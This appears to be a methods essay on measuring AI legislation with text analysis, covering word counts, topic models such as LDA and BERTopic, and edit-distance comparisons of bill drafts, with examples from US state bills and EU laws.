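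Members' own statements suggest that a positive tone in a bill doesn't mean its sponsors are less worried about AI. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* draws on a reporter's database of public statements and AI bills from as many members as possible. It reports that views now largely follow party lines, with Democrats generally wanting more guardrails and Republicans mostly favoring a hands-off approach. Democrats are therefore unlikely to be the less worried party. More likely, bills that impose guardrails often use positive words, such as "fair", "safe" and "trustworthy". Some of the mismatch may also come from timing, since Ha's bills end in 2024 and Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told NOTUS that bipartisanship on AI had since faded.

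Tone scores are easier to interpret when the subject stays the same. Waggoner found that early congressional bills on epidemics were remarkably neutral, while later ones expressed more pronounced sentiment. Both parties kept using terms tied to the epidemic in question, so a change of subject is a less likely explanation. But the trend could still come from a change in drafting habits, such as longer statements of findings.

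Ha acknowledges several of the limits: summaries can miss important details, naming the themes is subjective, and a dictionary can miss context. The finding that Democrats sponsored most of these bills doesn't depend on the summaries, themes or dictionary, so it is much more reliable than the findings about tone.

### New terms, exemptions and boilerplate

Word counts work best for showing when a term first appears and how many bills use it. A search for "critical safety incident" in the versions of California's SB 53 should find it only after the July 2025 amendments, and the result needs no interpretation. Across bills, it makes sense to count each bill once, so that one long bill doesn't dominate the total. A search for an English term can still miss bills in other languages. Pham and colleagues point out that bills in Hawai'i are sometimes in Hawaiian.

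Counting a new term can mislead if the term is a new name for something old. Lawmakers wrote about "automated decision systems" before many of them wrote about "AI", so a chart of "AI" alone would make interest in the subject appear to start later than it did.

Counts are much less reliable for showing how a bill uses a term. Suppose a bill states, "A developer shall carry out a safety assessment." An amendment then adds, "A developer need not carry out the safety assessment if it certifies the safety of its product under its own safety policy." The bill now uses "safety" four times instead of once, but it is weaker. Negation causes the same problem, since "shall disclose" and "shall not disclose" each contain "disclose" once. Embeddings and language models avoid some of these errors by taking context into account. Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam instead relied on categories of risk and harm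 that people had assigned by hand.

Boilerplate, the standard language that drafters copy from one bill to another, can also distort word counts. Many US bills reprint a federal definition of AI that refers to systems making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". A count of "decisions" would include that definition even in bills that do nothing about automated decisions. If the next draft replaces the definition with a reference to the statute it comes from, the count falls even though the law stays the same. Researchers can remove standard definitions before counting, but they should do so in every draft and keep a record of what they removed.

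### When staff write with AI

Comparisons over several years depend on writing habits staying roughly the same, but AI tools are changing how congressional offices write. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes PolicyNote, a FiscalNote platform that tracks bills and helps draft them. FiscalNote hasn't disclosed which government bodies use PolicyNote, so researchers can't simply exclude the bills it helped draft.

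In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record and every bill from the 118th and 119th Congresses through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classified 25 percent of the documents that members submitted to the Record in the most recent three months as AI-generated. The figure was about 26 percent for "extensions of remarks", written statements that are often congratulations or tributes, and 3 percent for floor speeches. These results depend on Pangram's accuracy, and the company that makes it gave Decker free access.

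The AI-written texts were wordier than the human ones, used "we" more than "I", and referred less often to specific bills. Decker also had the AI model Claude rate each text's ideology. In both parties, AI-written text was more socially progressive, by about 30 percent of the gap between the parties. Decker attributes this mainly to the style of the AI companies' models, and to differences in which texts offices use AI to write.

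The effect was smaller in bills, and it seemed to come from resolutions, which often praise or commemorate something, rather than from substantive legislation. This makes sense because professional drafters in each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel write much of the text in bills in a fixed style. So far, AI-assisted writing is probably a bigger problem for studies of speeches and findings than for studies of legal duties.

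AI-assisted drafting could still distort word counts, because wordier drafts lower the rate of every term that matters, even when nobody has removed anything. Decker also found that House members used AI much more than senators. If AI-written findings sound more upbeat than human ones, a study like Ha's on current bills might find a difference in tone between the chambers that is partly due to AI use.

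If "robust" and "trustworthy" become more common in AI bills, a researcher can check whether they also become more common in highway and farm bills over the same months. If they do, the most likely explanation is a change in how staff write, and the words are poor evidence of a change in what lawmakers think about AI.

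## Topic models: sorting bills into themes and following the themes over time

Counting words works best when a researcher already knows which words matter. Pham and colleagues first needed to find out what their 1,804 AI bills were about. The subject tags on legislatures' websites were little help. Maryland tagged one AI bill with subjects ranging from "Artificial Intelligence" to "Time", while Vermont's site had no tags for a similar bill. The researchers used a topic model, which identifies themes from the words in the bills.

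### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003). It rests on a deliberately unrealistic story about how people write. In this story, a *topic* is a list that gives every word in the vocabulary a probability. A topic about election deepfakes would give "candidate" and "audio" high probabilities and "hospital" a very low one. The author of a bill then does the following:

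1. Choose how long the bill will be.
2. Choose a mixture of topics, such as 70 percent election deepfakes and 30 percent task forces.
3. For each word, draw a topic at random according to the mixture, then draw a word at random from that topic's list.

The chance that any given word in bill $d$ is the word $w$ is therefore

$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_{dk}\,\phi_{kw}$$

where $K$ is the number of topics, $\theta_{dk}$ is topic $k$'s share of the bill, and $\phi_{kw}$ is the probability of the word in that topic. Suppose "member" has a probability of 0.04 in the task-force topic and 0.001 in the deepfake topic. In the 70/30 bill, its expected rate is 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.001, or about 13 uses per thousand words. About 94 percent of those uses would come from the task-force topic.

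In practice the researcher has only the words, so the software has to work backwards to the topics and mixtures. One common procedure starts by assigning every word in every bill to a random topic. It then goes through the words again and again, drawing a new topic for each one with probability

$$\Pr(\text{topic } k) \propto (n_{dk}+\alpha)\times\frac{n_{kw}+\beta}{n_k+V\beta}$$

Here $n_{dk}$ is the number of other words in the bill currently assigned to topic $k$, $n_{kw}$ is the number of times this word is assigned to topic $k$ across the corpus, $n_k$ is the total number of words in the topic, and $V$ is the vocabulary size. The small constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ keep any probability from reaching zero. The first factor is larger for topics that are already common in the bill, and the second is larger for topics that already contain the word often. If "appoint", "member" and "commission"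 often appear in the same bills, they gradually collect in one topic.

The researcher supplies a table of word counts, usually without very common words, and chooses the number of topics. The output is a list of word probabilities for each topic and the proportion of each topic in each bill. The topics come without names. One of Pham and colleagues' topics had "member", "task", "force", "appoint", "AI" and "commission" as its top words, and they named it "AI Task Force". In a footnote, Blei and colleagues explain that they use the word "topics" to help intuition, and that they make no claims about what topics are beyond their use in representing probabilities of words.

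### Adding party, keywords or meaning

Plain LDA makes no use of who sponsored a bill or when. The structural topic model, for which Roberts, Stewart and Tingley describe the software in *stm* (2019), adds this information. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) distinguishes two things that it can affect: *prevalence*, meaning how much a text discusses a topic, and *content*, meaning the way it discusses the topic. For prevalence, the model is roughly

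$$\theta_d = \text{softmax}(\eta_d), \qquad \eta_d \sim \mathcal{N}(X_d\Gamma,\ \Sigma)$$

where $X_d$ holds facts about the bill, such as its sponsor's party and its year, $\Gamma$ holds the estimated effects of those facts on each topic, $\Sigma$ describes the remaining variation, and the softmax function turns any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. A researcher can then estimate how much more of a typical Democratic bill is about, say, oversight, with a margin of error. The party label also slightly influences the estimate for each bill, which matters most when the text is very short.

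Eshima, Imai and Sasaki (2020) argue in *Keyword Assisted Topic Models* that naming and merging topics after seeing them compromises the objectivity of the findings. In their method, the researcher names each topic before fitting the model and gives it a few keywords, such as "employee" and "benefit" for labor. The model of how documents are written then has an extra step, in which each word in the labor topic comes either from the keyword list or from the whole vocabulary. The software estimates how often each happens.

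They tested the keyword model on 4,421 bills that reached floor votes in Congress between 1989 and 2016. Human coders had assigned each bill to one of 21 policy subjects. They also ran a version of LDA without keywords and matched its topics to the 21 subjects in the way that gave it the best score. On most of the subjects they examined closely, the keyword model still agreed better with the coders. LDA produced two transportation topics and none recognizably about foreign trade, and it mixed up immigration and crime. Both methods did badly on government operations, the largest category, because its keywords rarely appeared in the bills.

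This is good evidence that keywords help identify a congressional bill's main subject. Telling AI bills apart is probably harder, because a bill on hiring software and a bill on insurance software share much of their vocabulary.

Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, took a different approach that starts from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning. The software embeds each document, compresses the embeddings into fewer dimensions, and groups documents that lie close together. Only then does it look for words to describe each group, using a variant of the TF-IDF score:

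$$W_{w,c} = \text{tf}_{w,c}\times\log\left(1+\frac{A}{f_w}\right)$$

where $\text{tf}_{w,c}$ is the frequency of word $w$ in group $c$, $f_w$ is its frequency across all groups, and $A$ is the average number of words per group.

BERTopic can group "low pay" with "low wage" even if the two phrases never occur in the same document. In its usual form, it assigns each document to one topic and leaves out documents that don't fit any group. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) reports that BERTopic was more accurate and easier to interpret than LDA on AI policy texts. *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (Jiang, Liu and Fisher, 2026) compared the two methods on 14,238 survey answers. BERTopic's topics were more coherent, but the structural topic model was better suited to testing differences between groups. The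 answers averaged about 16 words, so these results may not apply to bills.

BERTopic can also follow a theme through time. It fits one set of topics to all the documents, then recalculates each topic's descriptive words for each period. In Grootendorst's example, the typical words for a topic about cars might include "Tesla" in 2020 but not in 1990. For AI legislation, this method could keep a theme together as its vocabulary changes from "automated decision systems" to "generative AI".

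### Twelve topics, seven clusters

Pham and colleagues identified twelve topics using ensemble LDA, which fits many LDA models and keeps the topics that recur. They counted a bill as belonging to a topic if the topic made up at least 25 percent of the bill's mixture, so one bill could belong to several. They dropped 45 of the 1,804 bills because no topic met this threshold, leaving 1,759. They then merged the twelve topics by hand into seven clusters, guided by how similar the topics' word probabilities were.

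| Cluster | Bills | Share in 2023 | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 (to mid-April) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content and generative AI | 542 | 17.8% | 32.9% | 21.6% |
| AI task force | 531 | 27.3% | 25.6% | 22.4% |
| AI and education | 335 | 13.4% | 14.2% | 17.4% |
| Consumer protection and system regulation | 319 | 16.3% | 11.4% | 16.8% |
| AI and health | 189 | 8.8% | 7.5% | 9.7% |
| AI and law enforcement | 144 | 12.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% |
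| Social media safety | 106 | 4.1% | 4.0% | 5.9% |

The clearest result is the difference between Congress and the states. About half of the federal bills (122 of 240) were in the task-force cluster, compared with about a quarter of the state bills. Every state had at least one bill on synthetic content, and New York had 55, more than the 45 in Congress. The high federal share of task-force bills fits the finding that the AI provisions Congress has enacted mostly commission studies or convene people.

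The ranking of the two largest clusters is much less certain. The task-force cluster consists of a single topic, while the synthetic-content cluster combines three: deceptive election media, sexual images of children and others, and labels showing where content came from. The two clusters differ by only 11 bills, so a slightly different merger would put task forces first. The merger would also hide a shift from election deepfakes to child sexual abuse images, because the cluster's size could stay the same.

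Under the 25 percent rule, a bill that is 26 percent about task forces counts as much as one that is 90 percent about them, so a bill regulating hiring software could be placed in the task-force cluster because it also sets up an oversight commission. The widely repeated figure that roughly 30 percent of these AI bills are about task forces depends on this rule. The researchers apparently applied the threshold before merging the topics, so a bill that is 20 percent about election deepfakes and 20 percent about content labels would not count as a synthetic-content bill, even though 40 percent of it is about synthetic content.

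The clusters are sometimes less about AI than their names suggest. One of the two topics in "AI and health" has the top words "patient", "nursing", "health", "hospital", "facility" and "certify", with nothing about AI. The five bills that the researchers list as belonging strongly to this topic are all Virginia bills about hospitals and nursing facilities, on matters such as visits by clergy and drug tests for patients. They probably reprint the hospital section of the Virginia code that mentions digital assistants, so the topic seems to reflect the wording of that section. In the law-enforcement cluster, the listed bills include one to repeal the Illinois Trust Act, a law on cooperation with immigration authorities, and one on showing a person's county of residence on Illinois identity cards. Anyone using these counts to measure interest in AI policing or AI in medicine should read a sample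 of the bills first.

### When a share falls and the number rises

Suppose legislators introduce 100 AI bills one year, 25 of them about task forces. The next year they introduce 300, 60 of them about task forces. The number of task force bills has more than doubled, but their share has fallen from 25 to 20 percent. A headline writer could use correct figures to claim either that interest in task forces is surging or that it is fading.

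Similarly, in the bills that Pham and colleagues studied, the share of task-force bills fell each year, but the cluster totals and yearly shares imply that their number rose from about 113 in 2023 to 204 in 2024, and had already reached about 214 by mid-April 2025. Consumer-protection bills fell from 16.3 to 11.4 percent of the total between 2023 and 2024, while their number rose from about 68 to about 91. Their share fell mainly because synthetic-content bills jumped from about 74 to about 262. Law enforcement is the only cluster whose share and number both fell that year, with the number dropping from about 50 to about 34.

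The researchers label these figures as percentages of each year's bills, but they add up to 100 even though a bill can be in more than one cluster. They must therefore be shares of each year's cluster assignments, which total 2,166 for 1,759 bills. The share of bills that concern task forces is somewhat higher than the table shows.

Topic shares must add up to one, so when one theme's share grows, the combined share of the others shrinks, whether or not anyone lost interest in them. In *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature*, Lee, Kim and Jin (2026) used topic shares to explain votes in South Korea's National Assembly. They handled this problem by leaving one topic out of the regression and interpreting each of the others relative to it. A study of AI bills can more simply report the number of bills beside each share.

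Legislative calendars can also distort bill counts. Many state legislatures meet mainly in the first months of the year, so scaling the 2025 figures up to a full year would exaggerate them. Texas had more education and health bills than any other state but holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so its absence may explain some of the apparent dip in health bills' share in 2024. A researcher could check this by recalculating the shares using only states that met in all three years.

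A topic's share better measures attention relative to other AI subjects, while a count better measures how much legislators are doing. Neither shows priorities directly, because a legislator can file a bill on deepfakes without giving up one on consumer protection.

### Party and framing in state bills

Eunji Emily Kim's Georgia Tech dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, applied a structural topic model to the full texts of its roughly 600 state AI bills. One of its questions was how legislators frame AI in bills and whether the framing differs by party. The model produced ten themes, including regulation of AI systems, data governance, education, healthcare, economic development and content moderation.

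Bills sponsored by Democrats focused on oversight and reducing risk. Republican bills emphasized school curriculum, safety and the regulation of content, and bipartisan bills tended to address data privacy, the health workforce and administration. *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* supports part of this pattern without relying on topics. It found that Democrats and liberal lawmakers were more likely to support consumer-protection requirements on AI.

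Most of the party differences that Kim reports are differences in subject, so they are better evidence of what each party pays attention to than of how it frames AI's risks. One bill on AI in schools might present the technology as a threat to children's privacy and another as a skill that children need, and a topic model could put both in the education theme. The structural topic model can partly measure such differences in framing by comparing the words each party uses within the same theme.

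Theme names also make it hard to compare studies. In Heonuk Ha's analysis of federal bills, it was Democrats who leaned toward education. The parties may behave differently in Congress and in the states, but "education" may also mean research grants and training in one study and classroom curriculum in the other. Comparing the top words and a few typical bills from each theme would probably show which explanation is right.

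Kim's other results matter for choosing which bills to include in a topic model. Bills were significantly more likely to pass when the sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor, and bills with more cosponsors also did better. A topic model of enacted laws would therefore partly reflect which party held power in each state. Kim also found that similar texts often came from legislators reintroducing a bill in a later session or filing duplicates in the same one. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference summary of what appears to be the same research, adds that copying between states was rare and mostly limited to definitions. If a legislator files the same deepfake bill three times, a topic model counts it as three bills, which may be right for a study of legislators' persistence but is misleading for a study of how many different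 proposals exist.

### How many topics, and do they come back?

There is no correct number of topics in a set of bills. A model may combine deepfakes and social media if it has too few topics, or split task forces by state if it has too many. Researchers sometimes choose the number for convenience. Carvão and colleagues, for example, had BERTopic produce exactly ten topics for each policy area, partly because their scoring rubrics had at most ten variables.

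A more systematic approach is to fit models with different numbers of topics and compare their *coherence*, a score for how often a topic's top words occur together. Lee and colleagues tried every number from 2 to 17, the number of standing committees in the Korean assembly, with 500 random starting points for each. Models with nine topics most often had the best score. But coherence tends to reward broad topics. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) tested models on artificial documents generated from ten known topics. Models with fewer topics could score well by combining related terms, without recovering the original ten. Grootendorst also cautions that coherence is only an indication, because people disagree about which topics make sense.

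The resulting topics also depend on the random starting point, or *seed*. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, repeated an LDA analysis with different seeds and matched up the resulting topics. The average overlap between matched topics was about 0.34, measured as shared words divided by all the distinct words in the two topics' word lists. At that level, two ten-word lists share only about five words. Clustering methods have the same weakness: *TriTopic* (2026) reports that agreement between runs was often only about 0.72, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

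*The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) points out that two models can have topics with different word lists and still arrange the documents in the same way. In its test, the random seed mattered more with 5 topics than with 200, which is a reason for caution about studies with very few topics.

The usual remedy is to run the model many times. *Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs* (Mantyla, Claes and Farooq, 2018) groups similar topics from repeated runs and scores how consistent each group is. *Improving Reliability of Latent Dirichlet Allocation by Assessing Its Stability* (2020) recommends using the run most similar to the others. That seems safer than using the run with the highest coherence, as Lee and colleagues did, since the best of 500 scores may come from an unusual run. But a stable topic can still be an artifact. For example, the Virginia hospital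 topic would probably be very stable because every bill reprints the same passages.

### Why two drafts are too few

Topic models learn which words belong together from many documents that use them in different combinations. Two drafts of one bill have almost no such variation, since they share most of their words. LDA would also treat the drafts as unrelated documents, although one is an edited copy of the other.

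Researchers can give a topic model more documents by splitting each draft into sections or paragraphs, much as *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* did with single policy documents. The size of the pieces affects which topics the model finds. *The study of short texts in digital politics* (2025) found that combining each US legislator's tweets into one document produced many more topics about particular states than modeling the tweets separately.

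A better option is to fit the model to a large set of AI bills, keep its topics fixed, and estimate the mix of topics in each draft. For California's SB 53, this should show the text moving from whistleblowers and public computing toward the safety of frontier models. The researcher should repeat the estimate several times. If the share of a single draft assigned to the task-force topic varies between 25 and 33 percent from run to run, a change from 30 to 27 percent between drafts isn't evidence that the bill's focus shifted. The large set shouldn't include several drafts of one long bill, because their shared wording could create its own topic.

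Topic models detect only changes of subject. If an amendment replaces "shall" with "may" throughout an AI bill, the topic shares will barely change. BERTopic can miss even more, because in its usual form it would probably assign both drafts to the same topic. Its default embedding model also reads at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a researcher who feeds in whole bills is comparing little more than their first pages. Two drafts with the same title and opening definitions would look identical to the model, even if their later sections set different duties and penalties.

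## Comparing two drafts word by word

Word-by-word comparison shows small wording changes that topic models do not detect. Programmers call the result a *diff*. Tracked changes in a word processor are a familiar example, with deletions struck through and insertions underlined. If both texts are clean, a diff is the most reliable way to find out what changed. Researchers also use diffs to measure how much changed, but that number is much harder to interpret.

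### How a program lines up two drafts

A program comparing two drafts has to line up the words that stayed the same. If it compared words by position, one word inserted near the top would shift every later word, and the rest of the bill would look new.

The standard solution is to find the *edit distance*, the least number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Researchers often call it the Levenshtein distance, after the mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein, who described it in the 1960s. Trying every possible series of edits would take far too long, so the program builds the answer up from shorter pieces of text. Let $D(i,j)$ be the least number of edits that turns the first $i$ words of the old draft into the first $j$ words of the new one. Then

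$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1 & \text{(delete a word)}\\ D(i,j-1)+1 & \text{(insert a word)}\\ D(i-1,j-1)+c & \text{(keep or substitute a word)}\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is 0 if word $i$ of the old draft is the same as word $j$ of the new one, and 1 if it isn't.

Suppose one draft of a bill contains the words "developers shall test models" and the next contains "developers may test large models". The program fills in this grid, starting from the top left:

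| | (start) | developers | may | test | large | models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| developers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| shall | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| test | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| models | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The number in the bottom right corner is the edit distance, 2. To find the two edits, the program works back from that corner to the top left, moving each time to the cell that the current number came from. This *backtrace* identifies the edits as inserting "large" and replacing "shall" with "may".

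In *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts*, Hermansson and Cross (2016) adapted this method to legislation. They count a substitution as 2, the same as a deletion plus an insertion, so the example above would score 3 on their scale. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same weights.

One of their examples comes from the preamble of an EU law. In an early version, the European Community "can make" a contribution, and in a later one it "is in a position to make" a "major" contribution. The backtrace lists one substitution and five insertions, although the change affects nobody's duties.

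### When a passage moves

Levenshtein's method exaggerates the effect of moving text. Suppose a committee moves a 100-word article on audits to a much later part of an AI bill without changing a word. The method has no operation for moving text, so it counts 100 deletions and 100 insertions, or 200 edits. Someone who saw only the total might think the committee had rewritten a large part of the bill.

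Hermansson and Cross wrote an algorithm called DocuToads (for "Document Transpose Or Add, Delete, Substitute") that counts this move as a single cut-and-paste. It uses a different grid. If two words differ, their cell gets a zero. If they match, the cell gets one more than the cell diagonally above it to the left:

$$m_{i,j}=m_{i-1,j-1}+1$$

An unchanged passage appears in the grid as a diagonal line of rising numbers, and a moved passage as a similar line shifted to one side. The program then works back from the end, choosing the available step with the lowest penalty each time. The penalty is 0 for keeping a word, 1 for a substitution or move, and 2 for an insertion or deletion. When looking for moves, the program ignores matches of only a few words, because a common word such as "the" could otherwise look as if it had moved from elsewhere in the bill.

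Moved text greatly affects the edit count in some real laws. When the Council and Parliament negotiated Socrates, an EU education program, in the 1990s, one version had a list of possible activities in a different article and parts of the preamble in a different order. Levenshtein's method counted 1,768 edits between the two institutions' versions, and DocuToads counted 396.

A low edit count can understate how much moving text changes a law. If negotiators move a sentence about testing AI systems from an article to the preamble, the sentence stops being an operative provision, but DocuToads would still count a single edit.

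### How well the counts match human coding

To test both algorithms, Hermansson and Cross used 20 EU laws in which two other political scientists, Franchino and Mariotto, had identified 525 substantive amendments by hand. Each law had a Council version, a Parliament version and a final joint text, which made 60 pairs to compare. They measured each algorithm's agreement with the hand coding using R-squared, the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. R-squared was 0.84 for DocuToads and 0.73 for Levenshtein's method. For the 2,328 individual articles, the figures were 0.76 and 0.70.

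These are good results, but partly because long laws tend to have both more amendments and more edited words. The 60 pairs also come from only 20 laws, so they aren't 60 independent tests.

The disagreements are more informative than the averages. Hermansson and Cross reread the 100 articles where DocuToads and the human coders differed most, and calculated how much of the unexplained variation would disappear if they removed each group:

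| Reason for the disagreement | Articles | Fall in unexplained variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same change, placed in neighboring articles | 39 | 29% |
| Small change that coders counted as an amendment | 31 | 1% |
| Substantive change that coders missed | 15 | 10% |
| Large change that coders counted as one amendment | 11 | 25% |
| Substitution that coders counted as two amendments | 4 | 1% |

The largest group of disagreements is mostly a technicality. When negotiators add a new article between two old ones, the program has to assign it to one of them and may not choose the same one as the coders. The 15 changes that the coders missed are a good reason to use software, since people get tired and skip things.

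The 31 small changes are the most worrying group for anyone using edit counts to measure importance. They make up almost a third of the worst disagreements but only 1 percent of the unexplained variation. A method could therefore underrate nearly every short but important amendment and still have a high R-squared.

Hermansson and Cross also tried to reproduce Martin and Vanberg's study of the German parliament, which counted how many articles of each government bill changed before it became law. They found the texts for 66 of the 148 pairs of bills and laws. When they counted an article as changed if it had more than 25 edits, their results matched the human count well, with an R-squared of 0.87. That figure is somewhat inflated because they chose the cutoff to get the best fit.

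R-squared fell to 0.26 in the comparison between the number of changed words and the number of changed articles. Some articles had several thousand edited words, but the human coders counted each as one changed article. The coders also counted an article as changed after about three edited words on average in some bills, and only after hundreds in others. Counting words and counting articles are both reasonable, but they can rank the same bills very differently.

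### Two words and sixteen months

The EU AI Act's rules on stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers moved the date to 2 December 2027 in a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). If the rest of the sentence stayed the same, a word-by-word comparison would show only two substitutions, "December" for "August" and "2027" for "2026", even though the change gives companies 16 more months before the rules apply.

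Two words make up less than one ten-thousandth of a 26,000-word law, which is about the average length in the German sample. Under the 25-edit cutoff, the article containing the date would count as unchanged.

Hermansson and Cross assume that larger amendments are generally more important. This is sensible because drafters of laws write precisely and have few ways to express the same rule, so they rarely reword a provision for style. Amending a law also takes votes and negotiation, which should discourage pointless changes. The match with human coding suggests that the assumption is often right. But the researchers acknowledge that it fails for negations and numbers, where a tiny edit can change a law's meaning completely.

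One or two edits can change what an AI bill requires or what it covers. Inserting "not" after "shall" turns a duty into a ban. If a bill defines a high-risk system as one that makes decisions about people "and" operates without human review, changing "and" to "or" could bring thousands more products under the law. Raising a revenue threshold from $500 million to $5 billion could exempt most of the companies the bill would have covered.

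A word-by-word comparison can just as easily overstate a change. If drafters replace the term "operator" with "deployer" in 150 places and define it in the same way, the program counts 150 edits even though the legal meaning is the same. Some researchers divide the count by the length of the bill, which makes long and short bills easier to compare but doesn't fix either problem.

The backtrace is more useful than the total here because it lists every edit with its surrounding words. A researcher can sort the list to put changes to numbers, dates, negations and words like "shall", "may", "and" and "or" first, then group identical replacements so that a renamed term counts once. Hermansson and Cross similarly suggest using word lists to give some edits more weight. Someone still has to read the edits, since a change to an ordinary noun in a definition can matter as much as a new deadline.

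### Do trilogues change laws more?

Edit counts are more useful for comparing hundreds of laws than for judging a single amendment. Pierce's University of Illinois dissertation, *Trilogues in EU Legislation* (2023), used DocuToads to count the edits between the Commission's proposals and the final texts of 295 EU laws from 2009 to 2014. The median law had 4,963 edits, and the counts ranged from 26 to 76,656.

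Pierce found that trilogues had no significant effect on the number of edits in three statistical models with different measures of a proposal's complexity. Pierce had expected fewer edits in laws that the institutions had settled in trilogue, because negotiators who reach a deal early have a reason to discourage further amendments. Longer proposals had more edits, as did those with more varied vocabulary, which Pierce used as a sign of complexity. Laws had fewer edits when the responsible committee's politics differed more from those of Parliament as a whole.

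An earlier study, Cross and Hermansson's *Legislative amendments and informal politics in the European Union* (2017), found instead that informal negotiation did affect how much the Commission's proposals changed, and that early informal deals were linked with more amendments. Laloux, in *The effect of trilogues on the European Commission's success in legislative negotiations*, convincingly explains the difference. About 19 percent of the 1,192 EU laws in the study's full sample, from 1999 to 2016, were so uncontroversial that nobody needed to negotiate, and these laws hardly changed. Grouping them with laws that went through formal negotiation made that group look lightly amended, so trilogue laws looked heavily amended by comparison.

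Laloux used a measure from 0 to 1 that roughly gives the chance that any word of the proposal changed. Laws from early informal deals scored 0.12 higher than laws adopted at the Council's second reading when the uncontested laws were mixed in, but slightly lower (by 0.04) when the uncontested laws had their own category.

A researcher studying AI bills could easily make the same mistake. Bills that set up a task force may pass almost unchanged because few people object to them. If the researcher averaged them with bills on frontier models that had gone through long public hearings, hearings would appear to have little effect on a bill's text.

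Edits can also be equal in number but different in content. In a separate chapter, Pierce found that trilogues limited changes in the ideological position of laws. This is weaker evidence because it relies on Wordfish, a program that estimates political positions from word frequencies. Wordfish matched human coders on which institution came closer to the final text in only nine of the 20 laws that Hermansson and Cross studied.

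### Bills written as instructions

Many bills give instructions for editing an existing law instead of setting out its new wording in full. The AI Act's new dates, for example, came from a separate regulation, which the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, dates to 24 July 2026. Comparing that regulation with the AI Act word by word would show almost nothing in common. To see the changes, a researcher has to apply the instructions to the Act and then compare the original with the amended version.

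The same problem is common in the US. Suppose a bill would amend a reporting rule by striking "30 days" and inserting "60 days", and the next draft inserts "90 days" instead. A diff of the drafts shows a change from 60 to 90 days. Only someone who checks the existing law will see that both drafts give companies more time than they have now.

The Data Foundation's *Version Control for Law* (2020) explains why the software programmers use to track changes doesn't solve this. Besides the problem of instructions, no single collection contains all current federal law, and deciding which section of one text corresponds to which section of another can take legal judgment. These points are sound, though the article first appeared in a newsletter from two technology companies, and one of them, Xcential, had an interest in making the problem seem hard because it had the contract to build the House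 of Representatives' comparison software.

Since 1929, House committees have had to show how their bills would change existing law, which could take experts weeks for large bills. In *Executing United States Bills into Law*, Mador-Haim and Hershowitz (2023) describe the system they built to automate this work. It looks for phrases such as "is amended", identifies the passage of law to be changed and the edit required, then retrieves the passage and makes the edit.

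On bills from the 117th Congress (2021–2022), the system interpreted 94.5 percent of about 194,000 amending phrases but completed only 69 percent of the edits. In about 12 percent of cases it couldn't find the passage that the bill cited, mostly because its database lacked some laws. In another 11 percent the passage didn't match the bill's instructions, for example because the words to strike weren't there. Some of these failures revealed typing errors or conflicting amendments in the bills. Researchers using a system like this could miss nearly a third of a bill's effects unless they also check its list of failures.

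The system is part of the House's Comparative Print Suite. According to a July report by the House's Office of the Clerk (2026), all House staff can use it to compare two versions of a bill. More than 400 have the advanced edition, which shows how a bill would change current law, and more than 70 Senate staff have access through a trial. The public can't use the software, but the House publishes some of the results. For instance, the House Rules Committee's *Comparative Print* (2026) shows the differences between H.R. 2289 as reported and the committee's own text of the bill. Outside researchers can also download the drafts and run their own comparisons.

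Sometimes the two texts are separate bills rather than drafts of one document. The House and Senate each write their own version of the annual defense policy bill, so someone has to match up the sections before comparing them. Defense Department staff used to build tables by hand, with House and Senate language side by side. *Comparing the House and Senate Versions of the National Defense Authorization Act* (Odell, Burton and Seitz-McLeese) describes a program that drafts the table. It splits both bills into small sections and represents each as a set of numbers based on its TF-IDF scores. It then pairs the House and Senate sections that are most alike and leaves the rest unmatched.

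For the 2016 defense bill, the table had 2,982 rows, and analysts had to check it because the program missed some matches and made some wrong ones. In one row, it paired a House limit on spending for a radar system with a Senate limit on an Air Force office's budget, though they share little except standard legal phrasing. AI provisions in defense bills probably cause similar errors, since many begin with the same wording directing the Secretary of Defense to do something.

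Another row shows the small-edit problem in a real bill. The House version let the Secretary transfer up to $5 billion between accounts, and the Senate version up to $4.5 billion. The sentences are otherwise identical, so a program that scores similarity would tend to rank this row among the least important in the table, even though the chambers differed by half a billion dollars.

### Who made the change, and why

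A diff of two accurate texts shows what changed, but not how the drafters made the changes. Hermansson and Cross note that the backtrace lists the fewest edits needed to turn one text into the other, which may not be the edits the drafters made. They might have deleted a paragraph on audits and written a new one on whistleblowers, while the program reports a series of word substitutions.

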